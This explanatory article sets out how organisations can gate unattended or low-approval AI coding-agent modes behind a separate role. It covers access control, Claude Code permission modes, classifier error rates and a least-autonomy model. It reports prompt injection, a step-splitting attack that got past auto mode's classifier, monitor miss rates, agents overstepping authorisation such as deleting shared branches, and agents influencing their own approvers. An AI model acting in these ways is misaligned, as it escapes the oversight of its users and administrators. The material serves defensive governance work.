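# Separating elevated-autonomy entitlements from standard developer access when deploying AI agents

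## Autonomy and access rights: the two things being separated

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or calling other services. Developers usually work with an agent through an agent tool, such as Claude Code, which connects the model to their files and command line and can ask for approval before the agent acts. Organisations already control which systems each developer may use. Some now also want to require a recorded permission before a developer can let an agent act with less human approval, or for longer, than the organisation's default. A developer could then have all the access their daily work requires without being allowed to leave an agent running unattended.

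The scheme takes nearly all its parts from access control, a branch of computer security whose basic terms date from the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". A principal is usually a person with an account, but it can also be a service or an agent. Authentication checks that a principal is who it claims to be, and authorization grants it access. When Ana signs in, the system confirms her identity, but she still needs authorization to delete the production database. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. An entitlement is a recorded permission to use a capability or resource, which an organisation can grant to a person, a group or an agent.

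In all but the smallest companies, an identity provider holds the accounts and confirms who is signing in. Applications then accept a token, a time-limited credential that states who the holder is and what they may do. Administrators usually assign permissions through groups, which are lists of users, or through roles, rather than to each person individually. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, illustrate the difference with Unix, where an administrator can quickly list a group's members but may have to search the entire file system to find out what the group can access. A role links a set of users to a set of permissions, so an administrator can quickly look up both who has the role and what it allows.

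### What an agent can reach, and how far it gets before anyone looks

An agent's access and autonomy determine how much trouble it can cause. Access covers the systems, data and operations it can affect, and autonomy is how much it may do before a human checks its work.

Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, have the same rights to a repository and its deployment script. Ana reads each command her agent proposes before she approves it. Ben gives his agent a large refactoring job, turns off the approval prompts and leaves it running unattended overnight. A review of access rights would not show this difference.

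Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 2,000 commands an agent proposes would do serious harm, and that the commands are independent. Ana's agent proposes 60 commands. The chance that at least one is harmful is about 3%, and she can still refuse it. Ben's agent runs a command every 20 seconds for ten hours, or 1,800 in all. The chance of at least one harmful command is $1 - (1 - 1/2000)^{1800}$, or about 59%, and nobody is there to refuse it. Independence is a poor assumption, because an agent that has misread its task will probably keep misreading it. But that hardly helps Ben, because his agent can build on an early mistake until morning.

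Ana and Ben share a blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. That limit depends on the agent's reach, while autonomy affects how likely the damage is and how long it continues before somebody notices. One can be high while the other is low. An agent that works all night on a disposable copy of the code, with no credentials and no network, has a lot of autonomy and almost no reach. An agent that holds production passwords but needs its user to approve every step has a lot of reach and almost no autonomy. The second agent is arguably more dangerous, since one careless approval is enough to let it damage production systems.

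Current guidance makes the same distinction. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software vulnerabilities, treats excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as separate root causes of excessive agency in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, and the security company Akamai describes the same three causes in the 2026 edition. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), names both agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data as things for organisations to limit.

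*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) gives an earlier example from banking, in which a teller records deposits and an accounting supervisor enters corrections. Both need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures, which write different things to the transaction log. A bank that recorded only file access could not distinguish their jobs, just as the access review could not distinguish Ana's from Ben's. The analogy is imperfect because the bank's programmers fix in advance what a correction does, but nobody decides beforehand what Ben's agent will do over ten hours.

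### Why least privilege leaves a gap

The standard answer to excessive rights is least privilege, which means giving a user no more privilege than the job needs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn break this into three steps: identifying the job, determining the minimum set of privileges for it, and confining the user to that set.

The minimum set of permissions is hard to define for an agent. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that the user states a goal and the agent selects the concrete operations as it works. Different routes to the same goal use different resources, and some routes become apparent only after the agent has read something. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask readers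 how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. A team that wants the agent to finish will tend to grant enough access for any plausible route, which is more than any single run requires.

Permissions that are reasonable individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read customer support tickets and post to a public issue tracker can leak customer data. A developer may have the same two permissions, but normally uses judgement to keep customer data off the tracker, and isn't there to do so when the agent runs unattended. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues from cases like this that least privilege is insufficient for agents. Permission reviews can also easily miss an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. Parisel proposes asking what authority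 arises when an agent's permissions combine with those of the other agents it can influence. This notion of autonomy is broader than permission to skip approvals. The paper presents a formal model with a worked illustration, which can be used to identify dangerous combinations but not to estimate how often they lead to harm.

Speed makes combinations worse because an ordinary permission doesn't limit how often it can be used. Permission to delete one branch also allows deleting four hundred, though a person doing this by hand would probably stop to reconsider after the first few. Booth and colleagues expect the scale and range of automated actions to grow, possibly exponentially, but they give no measurements.

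Agents also take instructions from text they read. In conventional software, programmers write the control logic and the program keeps it separate from the data it processes. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent instead works out its next step at run time from natural-language context that mixes instructions with outside material. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a web page, a code comment or a bug report, a technique called prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang propose distinguishing information from authority. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, but nothing in it should count as approval to send that report to anyone else. Least privilege limits what an injected instruction can achieve, but it does not establish whose instruction the agent is following.

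### The confused deputy

That last difficulty is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The engineers had given Tymshare's compiler a licence to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination. Because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

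The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler had a right to write in that directory, for a good reason. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to keep them apart. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state which authority it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not hand over one they did not have.

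A developer's agent is a deputy in this sense because it holds the developer's rights and reads text from strangers. If a bug report contains a request to paste the project's configuration file into a public reply, and the agent is allowed to read the file and post the reply, it can comply without failing any permission check. Tymshare's attacker needed a field that accepted a file name, whereas an agent can take instructions from text anywhere it is allowed to look. Ana approves each command, so she has a chance to notice a suspicious one before it runs if she reads carefully. Ben, whose agent runs unattended, has no such chance. Restricting who may run agents unattended reduces the number of sessions in which an agent can be misused this way with nobody watching, but it does not make the agent itself any harder to confuse.

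### Roles, permissions and sessions

Role-based access control (RBAC) lets an organisation write the restriction down. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed it for companies and civilian agencies, where the prevailing scheme let users pass access on to others as they saw fit. Under RBAC, an administrator assigns people and operations to roles, following the organisation's policy. A model that grew out of their paper became a US industry standard in 2004, according to NIST.

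Three rules make up the core. In these rules, $AR(s)$ is the role subject $s$ is currently using, $RA(s)$ is the set of roles $s$ may use, and $TA(r)$ is the set of operations role $r$ allows.

1. A subject can execute an operation only if it has an active role.
2. The active role must be among the authorised ones: $AR(s) \subseteq RA(s)$.
3. A subject can execute operation $t$ only if $t \in TA(AR(s))$.

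The "only if" in the third rule means that an active role is necessary for an operation but may not be sufficient, so an organisation can add further conditions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee who holds the supervisor role but may use only some of its operations.

Holding a role and using it are therefore different things, and Sandhu and colleagues build their model around that difference. They add the session, a period of work in which one user activates some subset of the roles that he or she holds. If $PA$ is the table that matches permissions $p$ to roles $r$, the permissions in a session $s$ are

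$$\bigcup_{r \,\in\, roles(s)} \{\, p \mid (p, r) \in PA \,\}$$

which is simply everything that the active roles allow, added together. They note that someone who belongs to a powerful role can normally keep it deactivated and switch it on when needed. Most computer users have met a relative of this in Unix's "sudo" command or Windows User Account Control, which Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* describes as ways to apply administrative rights temporarily for one privileged task.

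Suppose Ben's employer gives him a "developer" role, a narrower "test-branch contributor" role and an "unattended agent" role. He could open any of these sessions:

| Session | Active roles | Reach | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime work | Developer | Whole repository and deployment script | Agent asks before acting |
| Overnight, full rights | Developer + unattended agent | Whole repository and deployment script | Agent acts without asking |
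| Overnight, narrow rights | Test-branch contributor + unattended agent | Test branches only | Agent acts without asking |

The first two sessions differ by a single permission, which is the entitlement. An administrator can grant it, withdraw it or count its holders without changing anyone's repository access. The third session is more attractive for an overnight run. Because permissions in a session are cumulative, switching on the unattended role can't reduce Ben's access; he has to leave the developer role off. The model allows this, and it also allows him to have several sessions open at once in different windows, so he can keep his full rights for his own work while the agent runs with fewer. This would fail if the employer made "unattended agent" senior to "developer", because Sandhu and colleagues let senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, and every unattended session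 would then carry the full developer rights.

RBAC has limits that matter for agents. In the basic model, the user alone decides which roles to activate, so a busy developer may well leave them all on. Preventing this requires another constraint, such as a rule that two roles may not be active together. Sandhu and colleagues also place control over sequences of operations outside RBAC's scope, though they think other controls can build on RBAC. A role can determine whether Ben may start an unattended run, but it can't make his agent's permission to post in public depend on whether the agent has already read the support tickets. Finally, the model treats permissions as symbols whose meaning depends on the system that implements them. "May run an agent without approval" is a valid symbol, but it has no effect until an agent tool or the underlying machine checks for it.

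### Are the user's own rights enough?

One can reasonably argue that none of this calls for a separate entitlement. On this view, an agent is a tool like a compiler or a shell script, and developers have long left scripts running overnight under their own accounts without special permission. The developer is the principal and is accountable for whatever the agent does. If certain rights are too dangerous for an agent to use, they were probably too dangerous for a tired developer, and the organisation should remove them. A second permission also creates work, since somebody has to define it, review it and deal with developers who find it in their way.

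Much of this is correct. Reducing an agent's access is the only step that limits how much damage it can do, and a named person should answer for its actions. But the comparison with a script is weak. A developer can read a script before running it, and it will follow the same logic tomorrow. Ben cannot read his agent's plan at ten in the evening because most of it does not exist yet. Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's scheme, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not delegate that power to a nurse. Launching an unattended agent comes close to delegation, since the agent now decides how to use the developer's rights. Calling the agent a tool assumes that no delegation has taken place, which is the point in dispute.

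Accountability mostly works after the event. It gives Ben a reason to make decisions carefully, but he makes none overnight. According to Computer Weekly, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warned that more autonomous agents make effective human accountability harder, partly because people over-trust a system that has performed reliably before. The same over-trust can lead people to approve prompts without checking them, so the warning doesn't justify much faith in prompts either.

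The older vocabulary already allowed for this distinction. Alongside "permission", Saltzer and Schroeder list the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access and that creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. An approval prompt is a prescript in this sense, and an elevated-autonomy entitlement lets its holder waive it. Ben is responsible for the night's work whether or not his employer records who holds this entitlement. With that record, his employer knows who may waive the check and can revoke Ben's entitlement without revoking his repository access.

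## Deciding which agent modes count as elevated autonomy

A role called "unattended agent" is useful only if people agree on which settings it covers. An agent's autonomy depends on several settings rather than a single switch. Permission modes determine which actions need approval and who or what approves them, and developers combine these modes with containers, schedules and lists of pre-approved commands. An organisation has to decide which combinations give an agent more freedom than its default.

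### Properties that raise autonomy

Mode names are a poor basis for deciding which modes count as elevated autonomy. In *Choose a permission mode*, from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the most cautious mode is called "Manual" on screen and `default` in configuration files, although most new sessions no longer start in it. A policy that classifies modes by their properties will outlast changes like that.

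The most obvious sign of elevated autonomy is a lack of approval prompts. In bypass mode, Claude Code runs nearly every command as soon as the model proposes it. Auto mode is a weaker case because a second model still reviews the agent's actions in place of a human and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Unattended and scheduled runs are harder to classify because nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, and tools handle that differently. When a script starts Claude Code without choosing a mode, the session begins in Manual mode and refuses any call that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval beforehand. A nightly job that can only run a fixed test command therefore has very little discretion, even though nobody is watching it. The risk comes from running an agent unattended in bypass or auto mode. In an interactive session, auto mode resumes prompting the user after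 the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March 2026 that a scripted run would stop at that point, but Anthropic now documents that the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

An agent that can start other agents also has more autonomy, since one approval from the user may lead to a lot of work the user never sees. Claude Code's classifier checks a subagent's task before it starts, each action it takes, and its finished work. If the classifier flags the finished work, the parent agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top. By default, the classifier also blocks an agent from launching another one with neither human approval nor a sandbox, which suggests that Anthropic sees this as a way around its checks.

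Strictly speaking, open network access extends an agent's reach rather than its autonomy, but it still belongs in the decision. A web page can carry injected instructions, and an open connection gives the agent somewhere to send data. Both risks matter more when nobody approves individual requests.

A Claude Code session can look more supervised than it is. Wherever auto mode is available, a developer can switch to it from Manual mode with a few key presses and no confirmation. Bypass mode is available only if the developer enabled it at launch, but enabling it also changes plan mode, which normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In an interactive terminal, plan mode then stops blocking those edits, even if nobody has selected bypass mode. An organisation should therefore classify a session by the least restrictive mode it can enter.

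The other is the allow rule, with which a developer tells the tool to stop asking about certain commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands themselves. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules for interpreters such as Python at another 43%. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because an agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything the user can. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Manual mode applies them, so a developer with a rule for Python may have less review in Manual mode than in auto mode.

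### Comparing the tools

The table lists the modes of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The Copilot entries come from GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, and the Codex entries come from Anthropic's comparison of the two companies' tools.

| Tool and mode | What runs without asking the user | What can still stop an action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | File reads and a fixed set of read-only commands | The user, at each prompt |
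| Claude Code: accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working directory | The user, for other commands |
| Claude Code: plan | Reads, plus exploratory commands that the classifier approves | The user, who approves the plan before edits begin |
| Claude Code: auto | Most actions | The classifier, and rules that force a prompt or a refusal |
| Claude Code: don't ask | Read-only actions and whatever someone approved in advance | Automatic refusal of the rest |
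| Claude Code: bypass | Almost everything | Rules that force a prompt or a refusal, and a check on deleting critical directories |
| Copilot CLI and VS Code: ordinary use | Actions that need no permission | The user, at each prompt |
| Copilot CLI and VS Code: bypass ("yolo mode") | Actions that would otherwise prompt | GitHub names no exceptions |
| Codex: Auto-review | Anthropic gives no definition | Presumably an automated reviewer, judging by the name |
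| Codex: Full Access | Presumably everything, judging by the name | Anthropic names no exceptions |

GitHub's announcement is about letting administrators block bypass mode and is not a full list of Copilot's modes. The Codex rows are based on a competitor's description. An organisation should check how GitHub and OpenAI define these modes in the version it runs before assigning any of them to a level.

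Modes with similar names can also behave very differently. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on the tools as they stood in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded in Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, which has no classifier, was only 0.09%. Most of the gap between the products must therefore come from the models, so the test provides little evidence about whether one company's review mode is better than the other's. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

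### How much a human approval is worth

There is little good evidence that approval prompts reliably stop dangerous actions, which weakens the case for requiring an entitlement for every mode that lacks them. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, reports usage data showing that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. By August, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%.

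These percentages alone don't show that users are inattentive, because telemetry doesn't measure how many prompts should have been refused. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, and if only one in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests they read some things carefully, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

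In a controlled study commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for auto mode's classifier stayed flat.

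The testers worked in a test environment, and someone who might lose their own company's database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is very large. Humans refused only six commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Data from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret, because developers choose their own modes and may well choose Manual for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a production-level harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

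A sandbox also reduces prompts, but it does so by using the operating system to limit what a command can touch, so fewer commands need approval. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace, and denies network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, but doesn't describe the sessions behind the figure. The figure doesn't measure harm, but it shows that an organisation can remove most prompts while also limiting what the agent can access. A policy based only on prompt counts would treat a developer using the sandbox like one who had switched to bypass mode.

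People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting depends on the user being present and noticing a problem, which is a good reason to treat attended and unattended sessions differently even in the same mode.

### What auto mode catches and misses

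Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the classifier and its error rates. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, and allows file reads and edits inside the project without further review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither can lead it to approve an action.

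Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one incident the company logged, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches from the shared remote repository.

The engineers tested the system on three sets of actions. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of benign tool calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

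Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are overeager:

$$9{,}980 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \qquad\qquad 20 \times 0.17 = 3.4$$

The classifier blocks about 40 benign actions and 16 or 17 overeager ones, and lets 3 or 4 overeager ones through. Benign actions are so much more common that roughly seven in ten blocks are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is tiny. A false alarm usually causes little disruption, since the agent receives the reason and looks for another route.

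At the same miss rate, the chance of at least one harmful command in Ben's overnight run falls from about 59% to about 14% ($1 - (1 - 0.17/2000)^{1800}$). That is much lower, but still high for a single night if the agent can reach production.

These rates may not transfer to another workload. With 52 cases, a standard 95% interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so between 2 and 6 of the 20 overeager actions might pass. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic's employees may phrase requests differently from other developers. This matters because, in most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history. The default classifier model has also changed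 since March, from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that gave very different results. The experimenters placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Of 253 actions, 142 overstepped the agent's authorisation, and auto mode missed 115 of those, or 81%. It also blocked 19.8% of the legitimate actions. At these rates, about 16 of the team's 20 overeager actions would pass, and the classifier would block nearly 2,000 benign ones. An ordinary workload shouldn't be this ambiguous, so the figures show the risk of vague instructions better than they predict error rates in normal use.

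Auto mode may not stop a deliberate attack. According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a guide by a software vendor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger split an attack into harmless-looking steps and got an auto-mode session to run a remote program in up to 80% of attempts, with five attempts per variant. Anthropic replied that auto mode was "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

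Auto mode probably catches obvious dangers better than a tired user does, though it involves less human approval than Manual mode. A more autonomous mode is not necessarily more dangerous, and an organisation can reasonably let developers use one without a special entitlement because it is the safer choice for ordinary work.

### When the vendor changes the default

In March 2026, an administrator on a Team plan had to approve Claude Code's auto mode before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in.

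Morph reports that interactive sessions began starting in auto mode on every plan on 28 September, with version 2.1.284. Anthropic's documentation confirms the change but gives 2.1.283 as the first version, so the exact day is based on Morph's report alone. An earlier edition lists Enterprise plans and API keys as starting in Manual mode, which is consistent with a second change after August. The new default covers terminal and VS Code sessions where nobody has chosen another mode. Scripted runs generally start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

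This matters because elevated autonomy means less human approval than the organisation's default. Suppose Ben's employer wrote a policy in March that required an entitlement for "any mode with less approval than the tool's default". Auto mode would have needed an entitlement until the September update, then stopped needing one without anyone at the company deciding that it should. If the policy had instead said "any mode in which a human doesn't approve commands", developers who installed the update could have broken the policy the next morning by opening a terminal.

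An organisation can avoid both problems by setting its own default and recording the tool version it was based on. It could keep Manual mode as the default and treat auto mode as elevated. Administrators can enforce this centrally, although setting the starting mode doesn't by itself stop developers from switching. Alternatively, the organisation could accept auto mode as standard for attended work and require an entitlement for bypass mode and unattended runs.

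For ordinary coding, accepting auto mode seems better than requiring Manual mode. The tester study gives little reason to think that more prompts would catch more dangerous commands, and developers who tire of prompts can switch to bypass mode, which is worse. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The case for Manual mode is stronger where mistakes would do serious harm, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

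### Influence through approvals and other agents

Classifying an agent by its own mode misses what it can bring about through other agents. Parisel's theory of least autonomy addresses this with a formal model. It begins with a tree of the organisation's resources, with the whole company at the root, then its divisions, teams and individual systems. If two systems' branches meet at depth $D$, and $F$ is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for their sensitivity, the distance between an action on one and an action on the other is

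$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Before the multiplier is applied, systems that share only the root are $1/2$ apart, and those that share a branch one level down are $1/8$ apart. Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius". It measures how far apart two actions lie in the organisation, which is not what "blast radius" usually means.

One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared file or queue, the strength of the influence is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For messages, it is the greatest distance between any of their actions. If the strength reaches a threshold $\theta$, the model draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything it can do itself, plus everything that the agents reachable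 along the arrows can do:

$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions that agent $V$ holds, and $U$ counts as reachable from itself.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it passes three tests. First, no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a budget $\tau$. Second, the organisation has explicitly authorised every arrow. Third, no pair of agents forms a "collusion" pattern. Such a pattern occurs when an agent influences another whose access it can approve, when an agent influences its own approver, or when a chain of influence joins areas the organisation wants to keep apart.

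Parisel's worked example includes an agent that can influence its own approver, even though each agent's permissions look sensible in isolation. A requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue and approves or refuses the release. The requester can also write a market-risk report in Finance, and the decider can read a deployment policy in Engineering. These two resources lie $1.75/8 \approx 0.219$ apart, which meets the example's threshold, so an arrow runs from the requester to the decider. The value in the other direction is about 0.014, which is too low for an arrow back. Another agent in the example has no arrows but still fails, because its two permissions, in Compliance and Legal, lie 0.875 apart, over the budget of 0.5.

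The model is conservative by design. An arrow doesn't show that data has flowed or that one agent can command another, so the model may flag many harmless arrangements, and Parisel offers no data from deployed agents to show how many. The security team chooses both $\theta$ and $\tau$, and nothing in the example shows that systems which pass the tests have fewer incidents. Two actions on the same system have a distance of zero even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. The model also has no term for human approval during a run, so Ana's agent and Ben's would get the same score if they had the same permissions and connections. The theory can therefore supplement a classification of modes but can't replace it.

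The idea that approval is a form of power carries over most easily. If one agent can start another, instruct it or approve its access, the organisation should consider both agents when deciding how much autonomy the first one has.

### A scheme of four levels

The scheme below classifies a session by its mode, its environment and the sensitivity of the resources. The session's level is the first one, reading down from Level 1, where it fits every column.

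| Level | Mode | Environment | Resources | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved | User approves commands, or someone approved a short fixed list in advance | Any the developer normally uses | Any the developer may reach | None |
| 2. Reviewed | Classifier approves actions while the developer is present | Developer's machine, preferably with a sandbox | Ordinary repositories and test systems; production changes still prompt | None if auto mode is the organisation's default; otherwise elevated |
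| 3. Contained | Bypass mode, or any unattended run outside Level 1 | Container or virtual machine with a short list of permitted network destinations | Disposable copies and test data, with no production credentials | Elevated |
| 4. Exceptional | Any other combination | Any | Any | Elevated, for a named task and a limited time |

The most permissive mode available in a session determines its level. A session launched with bypass mode enabled is therefore at Level 3 or 4, even while the screen shows plan mode. Broad allow rules count as bypass mode because they remove the same prompts. If an agent can start another agent, instruct it or approve its access, the first agent takes the higher of their two levels.

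Ana, who reads each command, is at Level 1 if her employer has turned auto mode off. If she could switch to auto mode during the session, she is at Level 2 even if she never does. Ben's overnight run is at Level 4 if it takes place on his laptop, where the agent can access the deployment script. Auto mode doesn't change that, because a 14% chance of a harmful command is too high when production could be affected. The same run in a container, on test branches and without production credentials, is at Level 3. He has a good reason to set up the container, because it lets him work under a standing entitlement instead of asking for permission each time.

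Level 1 places no limit on resources, even though the testers caught few dangerous commands, because access rights govern who may touch production. If the organisation doesn't trust people to approve commands there, it should narrow those rights.

A scheduled job, such as a nightly run, in "don't ask" mode fits Level 1 if its list of approved commands contains only specific, predictable ones. A test command can be unpredictable because it runs whatever code the project contains. If the agent can edit the project and then run the tests, it can execute code of its choosing through an already approved command, so the job belongs at Level 3.

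## Building the role and deciding who holds it

An administrator still has to turn the entitlements in the four-level scheme into roles, decide who gets each role and for how long, and notice when somebody no longer needs it.

### A base role with additions

Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, a guide for administrators, recommends that most organisations create a base role for everyone and add separate roles for extra capabilities. In its example, all members get a "Standard Access" role with common features such as web search and memory. Some also get a role that adds only Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

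For coding agents, the base role could cover Level 1, plus Level 2 where auto mode is the default. The "unattended agent" role would add Level 3, and an "exceptional agent" role would add Level 4.

The same guide describes tiered roles as an alternative. An administrator defines "Full", "Standard" and "Restricted" tiers and puts each person in exactly one. This is easier to explain and audit, and the autonomy levels seem to fit it because they are already in order. The drawback is that each tier grants a fixed bundle of capabilities. If a company has five optional capabilities and people may need any mixture of them, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible bundles, whereas the additive scheme needs only five roles and a base. A company will define three or four tiers rather than 32 and put people in tiers that include more than they need, so a developer who needs only unattended runs also receives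 everything else in the top tier.

Additive roles have a trap of their own, which comes from the way permissions combine. Suppose a company doesn't want contractors to run agents unattended, so it gives them a "restricted contractor" role that contains only code editing. Cleo, a contractor, also joins a project group whose role includes unattended runs. Her permissions are the union of the two sets:

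$$\{\text{edit code}\} \cup \{\text{edit code},\ \text{run unattended}\} = \{\text{edit code},\ \text{run unattended}\}$$

The restricted role has no effect. Anthropic confirms that one of its roles can't remove a permission that another grants. To take the permission away from Cleo, an administrator has to remove her from the project group or remove the permission from that group's role. Tiers fail in the same way when someone belongs to two of them.

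A restriction can come from a ceiling that sits above all the roles. In Anthropic's product, a member can use a feature only if the organisation has turned it on and at least one of the member's roles grants it. With $O$ as the set of features the organisation has turned on, the member gets

$$O \cap \bigcup_{r} P(r)$$

where $P(r)$ is what role $r$ grants. Connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as the issue tracker Jira, follow the same pattern with levels in place of sets. Score "Blocked" as 0, "Needs approval" as 1 and "Always allow" as 2. If one of Cleo's roles blocks Jira, another always allows it, and the organisation requires approval, she gets $\min(1, \max(0, 2)) = 1$, so she must approve each call. The ceiling binds everyone equally, though, and can't single out contractors.

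Spending limits are an exception. On plans that charge by usage, an administrator can choose whether the higher or the lower limit applies to someone in several groups. Choosing the lower one would keep contractors on a low limit whatever other groups they joined. That would cap how long Cleo's agent could run, but not what it did in that time.

Nothing can remove a permission that a base role grants, so elevated autonomy shouldn't be in one. It could be included by accident, because the screen for creating a role offers an "All capabilities" option and Anthropic warns that the default settings for new roles are permissive.

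### What a vendor's role can control

Anthropic's guide lists four kinds of thing that a role can set: capabilities, administrative permissions, connectors and models. The capabilities it names are products and features, such as Claude Code, Cowork and web search. For models, a role can also cap the effort level. The guide doesn't mention permission modes. Going by that list, an administrator can use a role to control whether Ben gets Claude Code, but not whether his copy may enter bypass mode.

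Connector approvals come closest to a role that controls autonomy. An administrator can require approval for every Jira search by one group and let members of another group waive it, which gives the two groups the same access but different levels of autonomy. However, these approvals cover only a connector's tools, and coding agents do most of their work through the command line.

An organisation therefore has to define its own "unattended agent" role, usually as a group in its identity provider, and connect that group to something that can enforce it. Managed settings are one option. Another is to allow bypass mode only on a particular pool of containers, so that the entitlement becomes permission to start a job in that pool. The organisation can then manage it with the tools it already uses to control server access.

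### Keeping the user, the approver and the policy editor apart

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a bank, the clerk who enters a large payment can't also release it. For elevated autonomy, the person who uses the role shouldn't approve the grant, and neither the user nor the approver should be able to edit the policy alone.

The rule about approval is needed because if Ben approves his own request, the record shows only that he wanted the role. The rule about policy is easier to overlook, but someone who can edit the policy doesn't need approval at all. Ben could add production repositories to a role he already holds, or change the definition of an approved container so that his laptop qualifies. Many companies keep these policies as files in a code repository, so if Ben can merge changes there, he counts as a policy editor, whatever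 his job title.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a role with "Identity & Access" set to "Manage" lets its holders create and edit groups and roles, including their own. They can therefore widen their own access, so Anthropic advises reserving this permission for trusted security and IT administrators. Custom roles don't apply to owners, who always have full access to every feature, so an owner who also writes code would do better to run agents from a second, ordinary account.

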